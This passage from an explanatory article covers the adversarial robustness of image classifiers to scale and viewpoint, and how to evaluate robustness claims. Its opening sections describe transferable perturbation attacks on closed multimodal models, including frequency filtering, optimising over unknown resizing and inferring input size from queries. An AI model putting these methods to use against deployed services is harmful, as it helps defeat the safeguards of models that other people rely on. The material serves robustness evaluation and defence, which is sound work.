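Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) also favour coarse patterns in a later paper, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They argue that the fine, high-frequency part of a gradient tends to reflect the particular surrogate, while the low-frequency part is more likely to transfer to other models, so their method filters out fine detail before each step.

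### When the service resizes the image first

A closed service usually preprocesses an image before passing it to its model. The output depends on both the preprocessing and the model, and the attacker may know neither. If the service shrinks the image, the finest patterns in the perturbation may cancel out, as they do when a camera moves farther away.

An attacker who doesn't know q can treat it as another random transformation and optimise the perturbation over the sizes the service might plausibly use. In Guo's tests on image editors, perturbations computed over many sizes withstood an unknown reduction far better than those computed at one size.

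The success rates for M-Attack are weak evidence of how well it would work on large photographs, because Li and colleagues started from images only 224 pixels wide, which a service has little reason to shrink. A perturbation spread over a photograph 4,000 pixels wide would probably lose much of its fine detail before it reached the model.

Some systems may also divide a large image into tiles and process each one separately. Each tile is a crop that the attacker didn't choose, and its edges may move when the image size changes. A pattern that depends on the whole picture could be split between tiles. Optimising over random crops should reduce this problem, because it pushes each crop to resemble the target by itself. If the system also gives the model a small copy of the whole picture, the perturbation has to work at both scales, or the model may receive conflicting evidence. None of these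 experiments measured the effect of tiling separately.

Keeping the image preparation secret gives limited protection. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes how an outsider can estimate a closed model's input size from its answers, using tens of thousands of image queries. If a transferred perturbation fails only because the service's resizing blurs it, an attacker who learns the size could account for the resizing. Knowing the size wouldn't be enough if the model itself resists the perturbation.

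## What would support a claim that a vision system is robust to scale and viewpoint?

A developer who calls a classifier "robust to changes of scale" could mean that it does well when the size varies at random, when an attacker picks the worst size, or when an attacker alters the image in advance, knowing which sizes are likely. Each claim needs its own test because a system can pass one test and fail another.

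Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, y for the correct label, and t for a transformation from the distribution T. The random-view accuracy is

P over (x, y) and t ~ T of [ f(t(x)) = y ]

The worst-view accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets every view of it right:

P over (x, y) of [ f(t(x)) = y for every t in T ]

The altered-image accuracy lets the attacker change the pixels before anyone draws the transformation:

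average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ of P over t ~ T of ( f(t(x′)) = y ) ]

Here x′ must stay within the perturbation budget.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly at 990 of 1,000 equally likely zooms. The photograph adds 0.99 to the random-view total and nothing to the worst-view total. Its altered-image score could be anything from 0 to 0.99, depending on how far the attacker can lower it within the perturbation budget.

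Random-view accuracy is never lower than the other two measures, but a high score on one of those two doesn't imply a high score on the other. In the test on a thousand photographs, Inception v3 had a random-view accuracy of 70.0%, while it classified only 0.9% of views of the altered images correctly. A developer who published only the 70.0% would be leaving out the model's vulnerability to the attack, though the figure is accurate.

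If a classifier's label for each image stayed the same in every view, its random-view and worst-view accuracy would be equal. Gao's argument about random defences implies that this classifier would still have no extra protection against changes to the pixels.

### When the attacker chooses the view

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured worst-view accuracy for rotations and shifts, though not for rescaling. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width and height. They tested each photograph at 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. A photograph counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly in every combination.

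The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | One random view | Worst of 775 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| On random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| On the worst of 10 random views | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training on random views raised random-view accuracy by 5 points and worst-view accuracy by less than 2. A developer who tested only random views would have thought the training was a clear success. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of a photograph left the frame, the standard network's worst-view accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%, so cropping doesn't explain the drop in worst-view accuracy.

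Gradient methods work well on pixels but did badly at finding the worst view. Taking 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift left the standard network 63.1% accurate, while picking the worst of ten random views, without using gradients, left it 47.8% accurate. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many local maxima where a gradient method could get stuck. They could search a grid instead because a view has only three settings, whereas Inception v3's input has 268,203 pixel values.

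Ten random views are still a weak search when the bad views are rare. If a share q of views fools the network, the chance that k random views include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a network fails on 20% of views, ten views chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails on 1% of views, the chance is only 10%. Even a grid of 775 views gives only an upper limit on worst-view accuracy, since the network may fail at an angle between two grid points.

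Rescaling has only one parameter, so a fine search takes little compute. Covering zooms from one to three in steps of 0.002 takes about 1,000 passes through the network per image. Steps this small are reasonable because a zoom of 1.002 was enough to change the label of Athalye's first altered cat.

In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, adversarial training against pixel changes didn't make networks robust to rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift was 6.0% for an adversarially trained network and 2.8% for a standard one. On handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered this accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses each caused separately.

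### Does a majority vote recover the sign?

Lu's group had suggested that a car could withstand an attack that works in only some frames by taking a majority vote across frames. Attacks designed to work from many views can test this argument. Eykholt's poster, one such attack, made YOLO v2 miss the stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames and Faster R-CNN miss it in 40.2%.

Suppose the car votes over 11 frames, so it needs at least six correct ones. If each frame is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the vote recovers the sign is

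Σ C(11, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11

| Detector | Correct in one frame (q) | Vote over 11 frames is correct |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 27.5% | about 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.8% | about 75% |

Voting favours whichever outcome is more common in single frames, so it helps Faster R-CNN but makes YOLO v2 far less likely to recover the sign than if the car used one frame. Adding frames strengthens both effects. With 101 frames, Faster R-CNN would recover the sign about 98% of the time and YOLO v2 almost never. For an 11-frame vote to recover the sign 99% of the time, the attack would have to fail in at least about four frames out of five.

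Like Graese's estimate, these figures are only illustrative, because consecutive frames are not independent. If all 11 frames succeeded or failed together, the vote would perform the same as a single frame, at 27.5% and 59.8%. Real approaches lie between these two cases, and the outcome depends on where the failures occur. If Faster R-CNN's misses all came in one continuous stretch of road, the vote would fail throughout most of that stretch, however well the detector did elsewhere. A test of voting should therefore run whole recordings through the voting rule instead of calculating from an average miss rate.

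Engstrom and colleagues tried a related vote on single images, classifying several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each image and returning the most common label. On ImageNet, this raised the standard network's worst-view accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%, and the best network's from 52.8% to 56.5%. On handwritten digits, it lowered the standard network's worst-view accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

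An attacker can also optimise against a vote. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on EMPIR, a defence in which three networks vote on the label. A vote gives poor gradients, so the attack ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had found 13.5% at 0.1, a budget about three times as large.

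### What an evaluation has to report

EMPIR was one of 13 defences in that study, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original evaluations had included an attack meant to be adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence with known techniques. Twelve of the 13 defence teams replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues mainly concluded that no fixed set of attacks can replace one designed for the specific defence. They argued informally that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

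An evaluation supporting a claim about scale should first state the transformation distribution and the budget. The distribution includes the range of sizes, the probability of each, the interpolation method, and any rotation, noise or change of lighting. The evaluation should also report accuracy at each scale, not only the average, and accuracy on unaltered images at the same scales.

If the system is random, the attack has to average over the randomness while it computes the perturbation. For example, a defence called Mixup Inference blends the input with other random images before classifying it. Its original adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that ignored the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step, as in EOT, accuracy under attack fell from 57% to 43.9%. The same network without the blending had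 42.5%, so the defence added almost no robustness.

Averaging can help an attack even when the system has no randomness. Another of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small changes to the input, and their attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

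The attack also has to run until more steps no longer change its result. The next table shows results for one attack on an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other, tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Each row adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
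| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 0% |

In the original version of the attack, a pixel could reach the edge of its allowance only if all ten steps moved it the same way. The defence stayed the same while accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. An evaluator can catch this problem by doubling the number of steps and the number of random samples per step until accuracy stops falling, then publishing the whole series. The attack in the last row would have been harder to anticipate because it did not exist when the defence came out.

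Sampling error limits the final figure too. With n test images and a measured accuracy a, the standard error is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points for 100 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. The number of views per image also matters. If a classifier gets all of 300 random views of an image right, its true failure rate over the distribution of views could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence.

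Finally, a separate program should check that the finished images respect the budget. The over-budget attack on the multi-resolution defence made it look weaker than it was. Mistakes that make a defence look stronger than it is are more common, and two simple checks can reveal them.

One way to check an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation, after which the attack should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an attack on a speech-recognition defence still sometimes failed without a limit, and concluded that the attack contained an error. They corrected it and reached 100% success with small changes.

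One check on an attack is to run it with a perturbation budget so large that no classifier could remain accurate. One evaluation of a defence reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image the same grey, so the attack must have missed perturbations that work. With a budget of 0.031, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the same defence's accuracy from a reported 57% to 5%.

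Automated tools help but can still overestimate robustness. AutoAttack had already tested four of the 13 defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely.

### Training on difficult views

Worst-of-10 training made networks more robust to rotations of a flat image, but such rotations can't reveal the back of an object. Ruan, Dong and colleagues extended the idea to three dimensions in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). They collected 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes and fitted a neural radiance field to each. A neural radiance field is a model that learns from pictures of an object and can then render it from new camera positions.

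Six numbers describe a viewpoint v, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. For each object, the attack looks for a distribution p of viewpoints that the classifier finds difficult, and training then adjusts the classifier's weights W to do better on them:

min over W of Σ max over p of { E over v ~ p of [ loss of f on R(v) ] + λ · H(p) }

The sum runs over the objects, R(v) is the rendered picture, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which rewards the attack for finding many bad viewpoints. Without the entropy term, p could shrink to a single viewpoint, and the classifier might learn to handle only that one. Ruan and colleagues also let p have up to 15 peaks, since an object often has several unrelated bad angles.

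The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on renderings from the viewpoints that the attack chose.

| Network | Training | Photographs | Adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Random viewpoints added | 85.8% | 33.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial viewpoints added | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random viewpoints added | 92.8% | 67.3% |
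| ViT-B/16 | Adversarial viewpoints added | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The gain of about 50 points came with almost no drop in performance on ordinary photographs. A shorter paper by the same group, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), has the same main results, so the two papers count as one experiment.

The gains were much smaller on real objects. On videos of five kinds of everyday object, the trained ResNet-50 beat the standard one by 0.5 points for shoes, 0.9 for chairs and 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs from unusual angles, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Nobody chose these views to defeat the network, so there was less to gain. Still, the results are only weak evidence that the improvement on synthetic objects carries over to real ones.

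The range of distances was also narrow. The virtual camera started 4 units away and could move about 1 unit closer or further, so the object's apparent size varied by a factor of roughly 1.7. Like the printed turtle experiment, this one therefore mainly tests robustness to viewing angle.

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang trained one ResNet-50 on 24 kinds of change to flat photographs, including rescaling, blur, noise, fog and snow. At each training step, they changed each image once, choosing the kind of change and its settings at random. To test the network, they tried 50 random settings of each kind of change and kept the worst.

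Mean accuracy over the 24 tests rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline network was trained without any random changes, not even the random crops that are standard for ImageNet. An attacker who could choose any of the 24 kinds of alteration for each image would also reduce accuracy below the mean.

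On ImageNet, training a network on one kind of change raised its accuracy against related changes by 6 to 20 points, but on average had almost no effect on its accuracy against changes from other groups, such as noise for a network trained on rotations. A developer therefore can't assume that a network trained on rescaled images will classify foggy ones accurately.

Sehwag and colleagues found that training on one random change per image worked about as well as training on the worst of ten, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had found a gap of 20 points on ImageNet. This could be because Sehwag and colleagues used a smaller network with only ten classes, or because they tested 50 random settings instead of a grid of 775. A weaker search makes worst-view accuracy look higher, particularly for a network whose remaining failures are rare.

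Neither training method protects against altered pixels by default. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a smaller network only on the 24 physical changes, a pixel attack limited to 2/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adding pixel attacks to the training raised accuracy against them to 64% but lowered accuracy against the physical changes by 1 to 5 points. That is encouraging, but they applied the two kinds of attack separately. Measuring altered-image accuracy would require an EOT attack, whose perturbation must survive the physical changes.

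### Proofs over a range of scales

Testing can miss a bad view between two grid points, or a perturbation that the attack didn't find. A proof can rule them out. Most proofs for large networks use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability at least p_A, and every other label has at most p_B, the label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

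R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here R is a straight-line distance over all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

Rescaling usually moves an image much further than that, even when it looks almost the same to a person. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, get round this by covering the range in small pieces:

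1. Choose many scales s₁, …, s_N within the range and rescale the image to each.
2. Calculate R for each rescaled image.
3. Prove that every other scale in the range gives an image closer than the smallest R to one of those N images.

For the third step, they bound the largest possible gap,

M = max over s of [ min over i of ‖r_s(x) − r_sᵢ(x)‖₂ ]

where r_s(x) is the image at scale s, as before. If M is below the smallest R, and the classifier gives the correct label at all N scales, it gives that label at every scale in the range. If M is too large, choosing more scales makes it smaller.

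Calculating M is the difficult part, because rotating or rescaling an image involves interpolation. Blurring an image twice is the same as blurring it once by a larger amount, so the proof for blur can work directly with the amount of blur. Rotations and rescalings don't combine this exactly, because the software blends pixels each time. For example, rotating an image by 15 degrees twice is not quite the same as rotating it once by 30.

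Li and colleagues' certification method covers both rotation and rescaling. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, they certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images, meaning they proved that the classifier was right at every angle in that range. Engstrom's best network was right at all 31 tested angles for 61.1% of images. The networks differ, so the gap isn't due only to requiring a proof, but a proof gives a lower limit on worst-view accuracy, whereas testing selected angles gives an upper limit.

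In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker chooses only the angle or scale, so the guarantee doesn't cover an image that someone has already altered. The proof also assumes a particular interpolation formula applied to a digital file, which doesn't describe how the image changes as a camera moves towards a printed sign.

Ruan and colleagues' method, ViewRS, adapts smoothing to three-dimensional viewpoints by adding the random noise to the six numbers that describe the viewpoint instead of to the pixels. With adversarial viewpoint training, ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 41% to 77%, and its average certified radius rose from 0.105 to 0.150. ViT-B/16 reached a certified accuracy of 94% and an average certified radius of 0.201.

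The certified ranges are small. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to turning the camera by 3, 7 or 18 degrees, depending on the axis, or moving it 0.1 units nearer or further from a starting distance of 4, which changes the object's scale by about 2.5%. The smoothed classifier also needs images of the object rendered from many nearby viewpoints. This requires a three-dimensional model of the object, which a car doesn't have for a sign its camera has just detected. Like the proof for flat images, this proof doesn't cover changes to the pixels or to the object's surface.

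Could a proof cover both the rescaling and a prior alteration? In principle, the method for flat images extends easily. Rescaling is linear, so an altered image x + δ becomes r_s(x) + r_s(δ), and the label is safe if

M + ‖r_s(δ)‖₂ < R for every s in the range

The R of 1.16 in the example is too small to cover a perturbation that uses the full budget of 2/255 on every pixel value. For a 299 by 299 colour image, that perturbation has a length of about 4.1. Even if M were zero and rescaling left the perturbation's length unchanged, an R of 1.16 would only cover changes of about 0.6/255 per pixel value, less than one step in an 8-bit image. More noise would increase R if the probabilities stayed the same, but it would also make the images harder to classify.
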